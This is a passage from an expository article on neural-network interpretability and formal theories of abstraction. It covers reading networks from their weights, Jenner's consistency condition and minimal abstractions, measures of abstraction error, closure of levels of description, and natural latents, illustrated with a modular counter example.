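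Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested how far this ability goes. They planted a relationship in data on simulated hospital patients, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and trained networks to predict deaths from the data. Astra had to describe each network with a short formula. Without tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. It became unreliable at 3,457 weights, where it found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts.

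Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changed every weight but not the function. Astra read the altered networks about as well as the originals, although these symmetries would confuse a person. Size was an obstacle, however. When Astra failed on larger networks, it had given up on a planned calculation and described the network's behaviour around a single typical patient.

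With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. On these tasks, then, seeing the weights gave Astra no advantage over experimenting with inputs and outputs. However, the tasks covered only the networks' behaviour, not their mechanisms.

Researchers can also train a language model specially for the job, as *Weight Oracles* (2026) does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 99 per cent at simulating small transformers, with ordinary code doing the steps that involve no weights, but a model could simulate a network without understanding it.

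### What the methods need besides the weights

Bilinear layers come closest to being readable without data, because their important directions can be calculated from the weights. If the inputs are pixels, a person can display a direction as a picture to help interpret it, but for a middle layer, someone usually has to look at examples. Astra also had help with interpretation, since Liu and Yang's prompts explained what each input stood for.

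Gao and colleagues need data both to define the tasks and to calculate the average activations that replace the deleted nodes. They hope to eventually work without task data. The main components of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so a person might find the circuit by following the weights. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think tracing this circuit without task data would be difficult.

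Parameter decomposition depends on data because it defines a component's importance relative to particular inputs. If the data never included the input (1, 1), the method could mark piece B of the counting network as never needed, even though the network needs B to compute XOR. A decomposition therefore doesn't show how the network handles unusual inputs unless the data include similar ones.

People also choose the nodes' names, such as "quote detector", after seeing when each node is active, and a name may fit only the examples they looked at. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the string-closing circuit on the whole range of training text and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

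All of these methods also simplify the network. A circuit of 9 connections leaves out nearly the whole model and covers one task. A list of 205 components for every position in a text is still too long to follow, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune it further to explain particular behaviours. Astra's formulas were simplified versions of the networks, and Liu and Yang scored the formulas by how closely they matched the networks. The resulting descriptions are abstractions in the informal sense used so far, made from weights instead of activations.

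This work refutes the claim that weights are uninformative. It also weakens the format premise, since a different type of layer, sparse training or a change of notation makes the weights of small networks much easier to read. Simplification is still necessary because size remains a problem in any notation. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits behind complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large even if their method scales well, and they allow that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

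## What an abstraction of a computation is

Checking a simplified description of a network requires first deciding what would make it true. Jenner wanted one definition that would cover simplified descriptions of any computation, from a sorting program to a transformer. The definition he proposed in *Research agenda* uses only sets and functions.

### Memory states and steps

Jenner's definition of a computation has five parts:

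- a set M of memory states, each of which is everything the computation holds at one moment
- a step function f: M → M, which turns each memory state into the next
- a stopping test, which decides for each memory state whether the computation has finished
- an input encoding, which turns an input into the first memory state
- an output decoding, which reads the output off the last memory state

The computation encodes the input, applies f until the stopping test succeeds, and decodes the result. Doing this for every input gives the computation's behaviour. Jenner assumes that the computation always stops or has a default output for when it doesn't.

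Many kinds of machine fit this pattern. A Turing machine, for example, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its memory state consists of the symbols on the tape, the machine's position and its internal state. For a network, Jenner gives every node either a value or the label "undefined". At first only the inputs have values, and each step computes one more node in a fixed order. The counting network goes through four memory states on the input (1, 1):

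| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| After step 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | undefined | undefined |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | undefined |
| After step 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nine constants do not appear in the table because they belong to f.

### The consistency condition

An abstraction map A: M → M′ assigns an abstract state A(m) to each memory state m. Several memory states can share one abstract state, so the map can discard information but cannot add any. This alone is not enough, since A could be an arbitrary function that has nothing to do with how the computation proceeds. Jenner therefore requires a step function for the abstract states, f′: M′ → M′, such that for every memory state m

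A(f(m)) = f′(A(m))

This is the consistency condition. We can picture it as a square with m in the top left corner, f(m) in the top right, and their abstract states below them. We can get from the top left to the bottom right by taking a step of the full computation and then abstracting, or by abstracting first and then taking an abstract step. The square "commutes" if both routes always lead to the same abstract state.

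A simple example is a counter that holds a whole number m from 0 to 99. Each step adds 3 and, if the result is over 99, subtracts 100. Its step function is f(m) = (m + 3) mod 100, where "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. The abstraction A(m) keeps only the last digit of m, and the abstract step function is f′(d) = (d + 3) mod 10. From 16, the counter steps to 19, whose last digit is 9. Taking the last digit first gives 6, and applying f′ to 6 also gives 9. The two results agree for all 100 numbers, because subtracting 100 doesn't change the last digit. Someone who knows only the current last digit can therefore work out the last digit after any number of steps.

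The tens digit is not a consistent abstraction. The numbers 16 and 18 share the tens digit 1, but the counter takes them to 19 and 21, which have different tens digits. So f′(1) would have to be both 1 and 2. Keeping extra information can make an inconsistent abstraction consistent, but here we would have to keep the whole number. Any consistent abstraction that includes the tens digit must also determine the last digit, because the times at which the tens digit changes eventually reveal it.

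An abstraction can also be described without a map, as a partition of M, which divides the memory states into groups. For example, grouping the counter's 100 numbers by last digit gives ten groups of ten. A partition is consistent if, for each group, f sends all the members into a single group. Jenner later found partitions more convenient than maps for proofs, because many maps differ only in the groups' labels.

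The counter has nine consistent abstractions, one for each divisor of 100 (1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 100). Each partitions the numbers by their remainder after division by that divisor. The consistency condition rules out almost all of the about 5 × 10^115 ways to partition 100 numbers, but it allows two useless ones. The divisor 1 puts all the numbers into one group, and the divisor 100 puts each number into its own group. Further requirements are needed to exclude such cases. Jenner hoped that a theory would identify all the abstractions of a given computation, but he did not see how best to think about the full set even for a circuit of logic gates.

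The same equation appears outside the theory of computation, in Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which studies causal models. These models describe how some variables influence others, and one can query them, for example about how their outputs depend on their inputs. Suppose τ translates detailed values into high-level ones, and QL and QH are corresponding queries to the detailed and the high-level model. Lorenz and Tull require that QH(τ(x)) = τ(QL(x)), which they call "the fundamental rule of abstraction". If the only query is "take one step", this rule becomes Jenner's condition. Lorenz and Tull also allow τ to translate the question and the answer differently, whereas Jenner uses the same map before and after a step. They report that researchers have not agreed on which of several related notions of causal abstraction suits which situation.

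### Leaving out behaviour and leaving out mechanism

An abstraction can omit details of a computation's behaviour (its outputs) or its mechanism (how it produces them). Someone who needs only the first five digits of an answer can use an abstraction that omits the rest. Pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, may specify every output exactly but include only the instruction "sort this list" where the program uses a particular sorting method.

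The exact mechanism determines the behaviour, so an abstraction that omits some of the behaviour must also omit some of the mechanism. People often want to omit parts of both. Jenner imagines a network that plays chess by searching through possible moves, with one module that chooses moves while exploring a line of play and another that evaluates positions. This description would explain a good deal about how the network plays without predicting any of its moves.

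### Jenner's examples

The "black box" abstraction keeps a computation's behaviour but discards its steps. Its map A takes a memory state, runs the rest of the computation and returns the final output. For the counting network on (1, 1), all four memory states in the table map to 0. Taking one more step never changes the final output, so f′ leaves the abstract state unchanged. The consistency condition therefore holds exactly for every computation that stops. But applying A requires running all the remaining steps, so this abstraction does not help anyone understand the computation.

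A second abstraction also groups the outputs, for example by rounding a number or by recording only whether the output contains an even number of ones. This also works for any computation. Jenner found it less straightforward to ignore some of the inputs. If the memory state still includes the original input, A can check whether it is one of interest. But the computation may clear values from memory after their last use. In the counting network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both lead to h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no map can distinguish them once the inputs are cleared. Whether an abstraction exists can thus depend on what one counts as memory. Jenner was unsure whether this showed a fault in the framework or just an odd choice of abstraction.

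A subcircuit abstraction keeps the values of some nodes and discards the others. But a node it keeps may depend on a node it discards. If someone keeps h1 and y in the counting network but drops h2, they have to substitute something for h2 to calculate y. Substituting zero gives y = h1, which is wrong on (1, 1). Another option is to substitute the value h2 takes on a randomly chosen input. Over the four binary inputs, h2 is 0 three times and 1 once, so on (1, 1) this gives y = 2 with probability three-quarters and the correct answer, 0, with probability one-quarter. Jenner thought such resampling was generally the better choice. It requires a collection of typical inputs and makes the abstract step random.

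An abstraction can also group nodes into modules, replacing each group with a single node that computes what the group computed. In the counting network, grouping h1, h2 and y gives one node that computes y directly from x1 and x2. Some groupings are impossible. If x1 and y were in the same group, the hidden units would depend on that group and the group would depend on them, so neither could be computed first.

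Jenner treats a group as undefined until all its nodes have values. In the table, the group of h1, h2 and y is undefined in the first three rows and 0 in the last. The first three abstract states are therefore identical, so the abstract step would have to leave this state unchanged twice and then change it, which no function can do. Jenner solves this by adding a record of the current step to the abstract state, which he calls a bit inelegant.

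Jenner's next example is a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. It can be built as a tree of AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The tree may combine the inputs in pairs or bring them in one at a time. To abstract away from this choice, he considers the "frontier", meaning the values that the circuit has and still needs. The abstract state is 1 if every value on the frontier is 1, and 0 otherwise.

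If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the tree combines them in pairs, the frontier shrinks to 1, 0, 1, then to 1, 0 and finally to 0. If the tree combines them one at a time, the third frontier is 0, 1 instead of 1, 0. Every frontier contains a zero, so the abstract state is 0 throughout in both trees, and f′ again leaves it unchanged. A circuit of NOT and OR gates can get the same result for two inputs by computing NOT(NOT x1 OR NOT x2). On the inputs 1, 1, its first NOT gate replaces a 1 on the frontier with a 0, so the abstract state drops from 1 to 0, although the final output is 1. This abstraction therefore distinguishes between circuits that have the same behaviour but different mechanisms.

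In a tree of AND gates, however, the abstract state always equals the final output, so the frontier map and the black box map assign the same value to every memory state. As partitions, they are the same abstraction. The frontier map is informative because its formula is simple and can be applied without running the circuit. A partition leaves out the formula and records only which memory states belong together.

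The last example is a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine T if given a description of it. It usually stores T's tape and internal state in coded form on its own tape. The map A decodes them, and f′ is T's step function. Jenner considers T a very natural abstraction of the universal machine. But a universal machine could also first convert T into a different machine with the same behaviour and then imitate that one, in which case T's own memory states might never appear on the tape. Jenner thought it would count in the framework's favour if it could detect this difference.

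### Keeping some parts or merging them

Subcircuits and modules simplify a network in different ways. In an earlier post, *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, Jenner likens the difference to that between a chapter of a book and a summary of the book. The chapter gives the exact wording of only one part, while the summary covers the whole book without its wording. In mathematics, keeping some elements of a set gives a subset, and merging equivalent elements gives a quotient.

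Jenner suggests that the two approaches also lead to different kinds of prediction. Someone who fully understands one part of a network, such as the path through h1 in the counting network, may be able to predict the network's output exactly, but only for inputs where that part determines the output. A rough description of the whole network applies to many more inputs but predicts only some properties of the output. For example, "the output rises until the inputs add up to 1 and then falls" is true for all positive sums but doesn't give the exact output for any of them.

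One reader saw the correspondence between parts and inputs the other way round. On this view, a small part of a network is like a simple filter that can be applied to many inputs, while a high-level model is valid only for a limited range of them. Both readings fit some cases. Jenner described the link between parts and inputs as a vague intuition. The distinction between the parts themselves is firmer, although it becomes less clear as an explanation covers more of the network. Researchers studying how a small transformer does modular addition started with individual pieces but ended up explaining nearly everything the network does.

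Jenner thought that most interpretability research at the time studied subsets, and he wanted more work on quotients. Each kind of work can help with the other. For instance, if researchers could divide a network into modules, several teams could study the modules in detail at the same time.

His formal definition covers both approaches, because keeping only some of the parts also merges memory states. Someone who keeps h1 and ignores h2 treats memory states that differ only in h2 as the same. Likewise, keeping only the last of the two digits in the counter's memory sorts the numbers into ten groups.

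### Bisimulation and abstract interpretation

Computer scientists had related ideas long before Jenner. One of them, bisimulation, precisely defines when two systems work in the same way. It pairs states of one system with states of the other. Paired states must look the same to an observer, and whenever either system can take a step from its paired state, the other must be able to take a matching step that leads to another pair. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, recounts that researchers in computer science, modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) and set theory discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time.

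A consistent abstraction gives a bisimulation if each memory state m is paired with its abstract state A(m) and the observer sees only what the abstraction keeps. For example, an observer who sees only last digits cannot distinguish the counter from a smaller one that holds a single digit and adds 3 mod 10, but seeing the tens digit as well would reveal the difference. Bisimulation starts from two systems and a fixed choice of what the observer sees, whereas Jenner starts from one system and asks what can be left out. Bisimulation also requires that each system can match every step of the other. Jenner thought that simulation, which requires this of only one system, might be a better model for abstraction.

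Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about programs without running them on every input. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a unified approach to program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. The analysis works with descriptions of values instead of actual values, and these descriptions can be more or less precise. For example, the number 16 fits the descriptions "16", "even", "between 10 and 19" and "any number".

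Ranges show how abstract interpretation differs from Jenner's framework. If the counter holds a number between 10 and 19, its next number is between 13 and 22. This is a correct step from one description to another, even though the tens digit has no consistent step function. Such steps can lose precision, because a description in abstract interpretation must include every state that can occur but may also include states that cannot. If the number is between 95 and 99, the next one is 98, 99, 0, 1 or 2, and the only unbroken range that includes all five is 0 to 99.

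A reader of Jenner's later work on partitions objected that they are too narrow, because a partition puts each memory state in exactly one group and so gives it exactly one abstract description. It is often more useful for a state to have many descriptions of different precision, or for a model to specify only some aspects of what it describes.

Jenner replied that one can consider all the partitions of a computation's memory states together. Some partitions are finer than others, so a state has a different description in each. He thought the disagreement might be mainly about what to call "one" abstraction, but said he might be missing other differences because he had not yet read up on abstract interpretation. He still thought partitions were the right choice for his own purpose of discarding unimportant detail.

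The reply accounts for the descriptions themselves, because "even" and "ends in 6" can belong to different partitions, but it does not fully account for the steps between them. Jenner's condition uses one partition for every step, and the ranges 10 to 19 and 13 to 22 cannot both be groups in the same partition because they overlap. Abstract interpretation is therefore more flexible in this respect, but predictions from a consistent partition never become less precise as the computation goes on.

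### Combining steps and choosing an encoding

Jenner's framework requires exact consistency, which leaky abstractions do not achieve. He points out two other limitations. One is that every step of the full computation must correspond to exactly one abstract step. This is why the group of h1, h2 and y needed a record of the current step. It is also a problem for the universal Turing machine, which takes many steps to imitate one step of T.

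Suppose the counter adds 3 by adding 1 three times, and its memory also records how many of the three additions it has made. Starting from 16, it goes through 17 and 18 before it reaches 19. To describe this as "add 3 to the last digit", we have to assign abstract states to 17 and 18. If we assign both the old digit, the abstract states are 6, 6, 6 and 9, so f′(6) would have to be both 6 and 9. Including the number of additions in the abstract state would fix this, but would bring back detail the abstraction was meant to remove.

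Describing several steps as one is called temporal abstraction. A commenter suggested requiring only that the full computation eventually reach a memory state that matches the next abstract state. This resembles stutter bisimulation, a version of bisimulation in which one step can match several. Jenner replied that A would still have to assign an abstract state to every intermediate step, and that some computations might have lost the necessary information by then. He preferred to let each abstraction specify which moments count as high-level steps and to apply A only at those moments. For the slow counter, these would be the moments when it has completed all three additions. He thought the more important practical question might be how to find good moments efficiently.

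The other limitation is that Jenner's definition does not account for how easily people can read an abstraction. If someone replaces the ten possible last digits with ten arbitrary symbols, the partition stays the same and the abstract step changes only in its names, so the definition does not distinguish between the two versions. But a reader can no longer summarise the step as "add 3" and needs a table with ten entries. A table that size is manageable, but an abstraction of a large network could have millions of abstract states, and a person could use it only if someone found a good notation for them. Jenner was optimistic that moderate extensions of the framework could handle temporal abstraction. He was much less sure about notation, and was not convinced that a theory of abstraction should deal with it at all.

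## Which abstractions are worth having, and what happens when they hold only roughly

The consistency condition alone allows two useless abstractions of every computation, one that keeps the whole memory state and one that keeps nothing. Jenner added two requirements in *Research agenda* to exclude them. An abstraction should be minimal by some measure of size or complexity, which rules out keeping everything. It should also help predict specific aspects of the output that someone cares about, which rules out keeping nothing. Jenner thought these requirements and the consistency condition might be enough, but he admitted that their vagueness hides a lot of the difficulty.

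### Minimal abstractions

We can compare some abstractions without measuring their size. One abstraction is coarser than another if the finer one's abstract state always determines the coarser one's. For example, a number's last digit determines whether the number is even, so "odd or even" is coarser than "last digit". Other pairs can't be ordered this way. A number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder after division by 4, since 10 and 20 have the same last digit but different remainders. The remainder doesn't determine the last digit either, since 10 and 14 have the same remainder but different last digits.

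Even with such pairs, one abstraction is always the coarsest among all the consistent abstractions that contain a given piece of information. Jenner first listed this as an open question, because two abstractions might both predict what we want, with neither coarser than the other and nothing coarser than both that also predicts it. Jenner later proved that this cannot happen.

His proof uses what he calls the completion operator, which acts on partitions of the memory states. We start with a partition that records the information we want. The operator splits the partition's groups so that two memory states stay together only if one step of the computation takes them into the same group. A partition is consistent exactly when the operator leaves it unchanged.

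The rest follows from the Knaster-Tarski theorem. Partitions form a complete lattice, which means that any collection of them has one coarsest partition that contains all their information and one finest partition that contains only what they share. The completion operator preserves order, since a finer partition never has a coarser completion. The theorem guarantees that such an operator leaves at least one partition unchanged, and that one of the unchanged partitions is coarser than all the others. That partition is the coarsest consistent abstraction with the information we asked for.

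If there are finitely many memory states, we can find this abstraction by applying the operator repeatedly until nothing changes. For example, suppose we want to know at every step whether the number in the counter that adds 3 modulo 100 ends in 0. We start with two groups, the numbers that end in 0 and all the others. The first application separates the numbers that end in 7, because one step takes them to a number ending in 0. The next separates those that end in 4, which need two steps. After eight applications, each of the ten last digits has its own group. The minimal abstraction is therefore the last digit, with ten abstract states instead of 100.

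### Two ways in which minimality disappoints

The same procedure gives a much worse result if we want the tens digit. We start with ten groups, one for each tens digit. A number's tens digit goes up on the next step only if its last digit is 7, 8 or 9, so the first application splits each group in two. Each further application makes the tens digit predictable one step further ahead:

| Applications | How each group of ten splits by last digit | Groups in total |
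|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0–6, 7–9 | 20 |
| 2 | 0–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 30 |
| 3 | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 40 |
| 9 | every digit separate | 100 |

After nine applications, every number is in a group of its own. Predicting the tens digit exactly at every later step therefore requires the whole counter, so the minimal abstraction is the full computation, one of the two useless ones. In *Research agenda*, Jenner had expected this definition of minimality to often return the full computation in practice, because it puts infinite weight on consistency and on the required information.

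Jenner noticed the other disappointment after he had written up the longer proof. When only the output matters, the minimal abstraction is the black box, whose map runs the rest of the computation and returns the output, or whichever aspect of it we want. It is minimal because any other abstraction that lets us work out the output must determine the black box's abstract state, which is that output.

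For the counting network on binary inputs, this minimal abstraction has two abstract states, 0 and 1. It doesn't show that the network counts anything, because all the computation now happens in the map to those states.

Jenner concluded that the abstraction map itself has to be simple, meaning it has a short description or takes little computation. A map that adds the counting network's two inputs has three abstract states, one more than the black box, but it needs only one addition. Simplicity also matters in tests on trained networks, because unrestricted maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

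The simplest map just copies the memory state, so a simple map is not enough. We have to balance the simplicity of the map against the size of the abstraction, and Jenner did not propose how to weigh the two. When a reader asked what minimal abstractions in his original sense were for, he replied that he had become much less convinced that they were useful.

### Abstractions that leak

People rarely need to predict the tens digit exactly. If all 100 numbers are equally likely, the last digit is 7, 8 or 9 with probability 3/10, so we can reasonably describe the counter by saying that the tens digit goes up by one with probability 3/10 and otherwise stays the same. This is a leaky abstraction with ten abstract states. Unlike an exact abstraction, it has a random abstract step and depends on a probability distribution over inputs or memory states, two differences that Jenner anticipated.

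A different distribution gives different predictions. If the counter always starts from a number ending in 0, the tens digit is certain to stay the same for three steps and go up on the fourth. Jenner suggests that the distribution may also affect which descriptions of a neural network make sense. Suppose part of a network detects trees in photographs. If the network receives only random noise, it is much less clear that "tree detector" is a meaningful description of that part.

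Small leaks can also add up. Suppose we use the probability of 3/10 for each step and treat the steps as independent. Over two steps, this gives a 9 per cent chance that the tens digit goes up twice. This never happens, because the last digit is 0, 1 or 2 right after the tens digit goes up. Over ten steps, the counter adds 30, so the tens digit always goes up exactly three times, but the leaky abstraction gives this outcome a probability of only 27 per cent. It predicts any single step as well as is possible from the tens digit alone, but it predicts longer runs poorly.

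### Measuring the error

Researchers who study causal models have proposed several ways to measure how much an abstraction leaks. In these models, equations determine the values of the variables, and an intervention overrides some of the equations. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, compare the two routes of the consistency condition for each intervention. One route runs the detailed model and then abstracts the result. The other abstracts the intervention and then runs the high-level model. The error is the largest distance between the two results:

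error = max over u and i of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, i′))

Here L is the detailed model, H is the high-level model, u is the background conditions, i is the intervention, and u′ and i′ are the high-level translations of u and i. The map τ turns detailed states into high-level ones, and d measures the distance between high-level states. If the background conditions can be translated in several ways, the definition uses the translation with the smallest error. A high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the error is at most α, and the abstraction is exact if the error is 0.

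Interventions count only if they have a high-level translation. The choice of d depends on the application. For example, a researcher who does not care about errors in predicting people's height can give height a weight of zero. Beckers and colleagues therefore leave d unspecified, although they note that it makes a crucial difference to how good an abstraction looks.

To apply this to the counter, we can intervene by setting the current number, then compare the predicted next tens digit with the actual one. The rule "the tens digit stays the same" is sometimes wrong by one, so its worst-case error is 1. The rule "the tens digit always goes up" has the same worst-case error, even though it is wrong much more often.

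Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages the error, using a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that could carry out each high-level one. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F can ignore the possibility that the heater will overheat one corner and leave the rest freezing. If all last digits are equally likely, the average error is 0.3 for "stays the same" and 0.7 for "always goes up", so the average can separate the two rules. A further version measures the probability of a serious error instead of the average error, which may suit safety applications better.

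Better high-level equations do not always remove the error. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which no change to these equations would make the abstraction exact. The tens digit is another example, because no deterministic rule that uses only the current tens digit can always predict the next one.

If the models are probabilistic, the two routes give probability distributions, so we need a distance between them. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero only if two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. They calculate it for each pair of causes and effects and take the largest value as the abstraction's overall error.

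Their own example shows that low error is not enough to make an abstraction worth having. In one laboratory's model, smoking leads to tar deposits, which lead to lung cancer. Another laboratory's model links smoking directly to a health index. The second model has an error of about 0.385 as an abstraction of the first. A model with a single state keeps nothing from the first model, but it has an error of 0 because it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

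Zennaro and colleagues therefore define other measures. One translates the high-level prediction back into detailed outcomes and compares these with the detailed model's prediction, so lost detail counts as an error. The translation spreads probability evenly over all the detailed outcomes that fit, which may be physically unrealistic. They recommend choosing a measure according to what the abstraction is for. A laboratory needs to recover the lost detail if it wants to replace part of a model with one that takes less computation, but not if it only wants both models to select the same patients for further tests.

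### Whether to start with the exact case

One commenter under *Research agenda* thought Jenner had his priorities backwards. Abstractions almost always leak, the commenter argued, so a theory should focus on the problems that leaks cause, rather than treat exact abstractions as the norm and all others as approximations to them. The commenter guessed that a safety result requiring exact consistency has only a 20 per cent chance of being useful and probably leaves out 90 per cent of the work.

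Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction people use to analyse neural networks will be leaky, but disagreed about how much this changes. Errors might accumulate in ways that are hard to handle, but other problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, arise even when abstractions are exact. He thought it reasonable to start with exact abstractions as long as the insights carry over to leaky ones, and he had begun to look at leaky abstractions to check this.

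The counter gives both of them some support. Requiring exactness gave back all 100 states, so any useful description of the tens digit has to be leaky, as the commenter would expect. The uniqueness result also fails once we allow errors, because ten groups with a larger error and 20 groups with a smaller one are both reasonable choices. Jenner himself noted that his conditions then become competing objectives. But the completion operator is still useful. If we apply it only once, we get 20 groups that predict the next tens digit exactly, and each further application adds ten groups and extends the prediction by one step.

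The commenter also doubted that most problems have a single best abstraction. Jenner largely agreed. He was hopeful about a general framework, but expected many computations to have several reasonable abstractions, and the best one to depend on what it was used for.

### Levels that work like software

Two other lines of work use information theory to identify good abstractions without starting from a particular use. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a high-level description of any system is self-contained, as it is for an ordinary computer program. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

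They answer by grouping histories. Two histories of a system belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same predictions about the system's future. The causal states and the transitions between them form the system's ε-machine, which is the smallest machine that predicts as well as the full history. One can build such a machine for the detailed system, and another for a high-level description that sees only part of the detail. Rosas and colleagues then define three kinds of closure:

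- A description has information closure if its own history predicts its future as well as the detailed history does.
- It has causal closure if its own history reveals every distinction between detailed histories that matters for its future.
- It has computational closure if one can get its ε-machine by merging states of the detailed system's ε-machine.

Information closure and causal closure are provably equivalent. Both imply computational closure if the description depends only on the system's current state, but computational closure does not imply either of them. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, summarises these results but questions how they relate to the older idea that emergent phenomena are novel.

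The counter's last digit has all three kinds of closure, and its ε-machine has ten states. The tens digit isn't a consistent abstraction, but it also has all three kinds of closure, because closure allows predictions from the whole history. Anyone who has watched the tens digit for long enough knows when it goes up, so they can work out the last digit and predict the tens digit just as well as someone who sees the whole number.

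The tens digit's ε-machine is no simpler than the counter's. Both have 100 states, so Rosas and colleagues would classify the tens digit and the counter as computationally equivalent. This agrees with Jenner's result that the minimal consistent abstraction containing the tens digit is the whole counter. For a deterministic computation, both methods group memory states by the chosen quantity's future values. Jenner's method also keeps the quantity's current value, which makes no difference here.

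An abstraction can have random steps without leaking. In a simple model of a gas, n molecules are spread across two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so knowing where each molecule is would not help predict the next value of z. This randomness comes from the gas itself, whereas the tens digit looks random only when the last digit is hidden.

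The gas model works partly because its molecules are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that the physics of gases was a good precedent for understanding brains, whose cells are not. Rosas and colleagues have an example that partly answers this doubt. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which every unit is either 1 or −1 and the weights store a number of patterns. The similarity between the network's current state and pattern number k is

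Zk = (1/n)·(the sum over all units of the unit's value in pattern k times its current value)

A similarity of 1 means that the state matches the pattern exactly. Given the formula for the weights, each unit's total input depends on the rest of the network only through these similarities. The similarities therefore determine the probabilities of the next state, and so of the next similarities. For a network with 1,000 units and five patterns, the five similarities are enough to predict how closely the network will match each pattern from then on.

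Each unit of a Hopfield network has its own values in the stored patterns, so the units are not interchangeable. A neural network can therefore have an exact and much smaller abstraction even when its parts are not interchangeable. However, this network's weights come from a formula that practically guarantees the abstraction, so the example does not show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

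Rosas and colleagues arrange the ε-machines of all closed levels of description in a lattice, from the machine of the detailed system down to a machine with a single state, and propose this lattice as a blueprint of the system. For the counter, the lattice contains nine machines, which correspond to the nine consistent abstractions. The lattice removes some clutter, because two exact copies of a process count as one computation and pure noise counts as none. But it does not pick out a best level, so someone who wants to use a level still has to choose one.

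The framework doesn't exclude the black box either, because any quantity that never changes has information closure, and the black box's abstract state never changes. The problem does show in its ε-machine, where every state leads only to itself, so nothing happens at the abstract level. Jenner wanted to limit the computation needed to produce the high-level description, but Rosas and his co-authors leave the study of that computation to future work. They also say that large ε-machines are hard to estimate from data, so their theory is not straightforward to apply to large systems.

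### Natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has mostly studied abstractions of the physical world. In "Abstraction = Information at a Distance", a post in his series *Abstraction 2020*, he proposes that noise wipes out most details of an object before they can affect anything far away, and that a good abstraction of the object keeps what survives. If the environment determines what survives, different minds in the same environment might arrive at much the same concepts, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis.

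For example, suppose a noisy version of the counter adds 3 at each step, plus a random multiple of ten from 0 to 90, each equally likely. The noise removes all information about the previous tens digit but doesn't affect the last digit, so someone who wants to predict the number ten steps later needs to remember only the last digit. The original counter has no noise, so it never loses any detail and the whole number stays relevant. Jenner raised this as a possible obstacle to applying Wentworth's ideas to fully known deterministic computations.

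Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the question of shared concepts into a mathematical one. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, X1 and X2, and their models make the same predictions. Each model explains the observations with a hidden variable, called a latent, but the two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. They find that her latent must satisfy two conditions:

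- Mediation: once we know the latent, X1 tells us nothing more about X2.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two distant regions. The temperature explains everything the regions have in common and can be measured in either one. In the noisy counter, the last digit is a natural latent for the current number and the number ten steps later. Ten steps add 30 plus some multiples of ten, so the last digit stays the same, and the two tens digits are independent.

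The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, the mediating latent must contain all the information X1 and X2 share. If X1 and X2 each reveal the redundant latent on their own, that latent is part of what they share, so the mediating latent determines it. Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's and Bob's models to satisfy mediation, so if Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's must determine it.

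No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, so it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A natural latent is therefore minimal, since every other mediating latent contains at least as much information. It is also unique apart from relabelling, because two natural latents determine each other. These results resemble Jenner's theorem, but they don't require anyone to specify in advance what the abstraction should predict. They also hold approximately when the conditions do. If a latent leaves only a little dependence between X1 and X2, and X1 and X2 each leave only a little uncertainty about the latent, then Bob's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell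 thus account for approximate abstractions from the start, as the commenter under Jenner's post wanted.

Unlike Jenner's minimal abstractions, natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can calculate from either X1 or X2, always with the same result, and that accounts for all the dependence between them. If the noisy counter occasionally added 4 instead of 3, its last digits now and ten steps later would usually, but not always, be related in the same way. An exact natural latent would no longer exist, but the last digit would still be an approximate one if such slips were rare enough.

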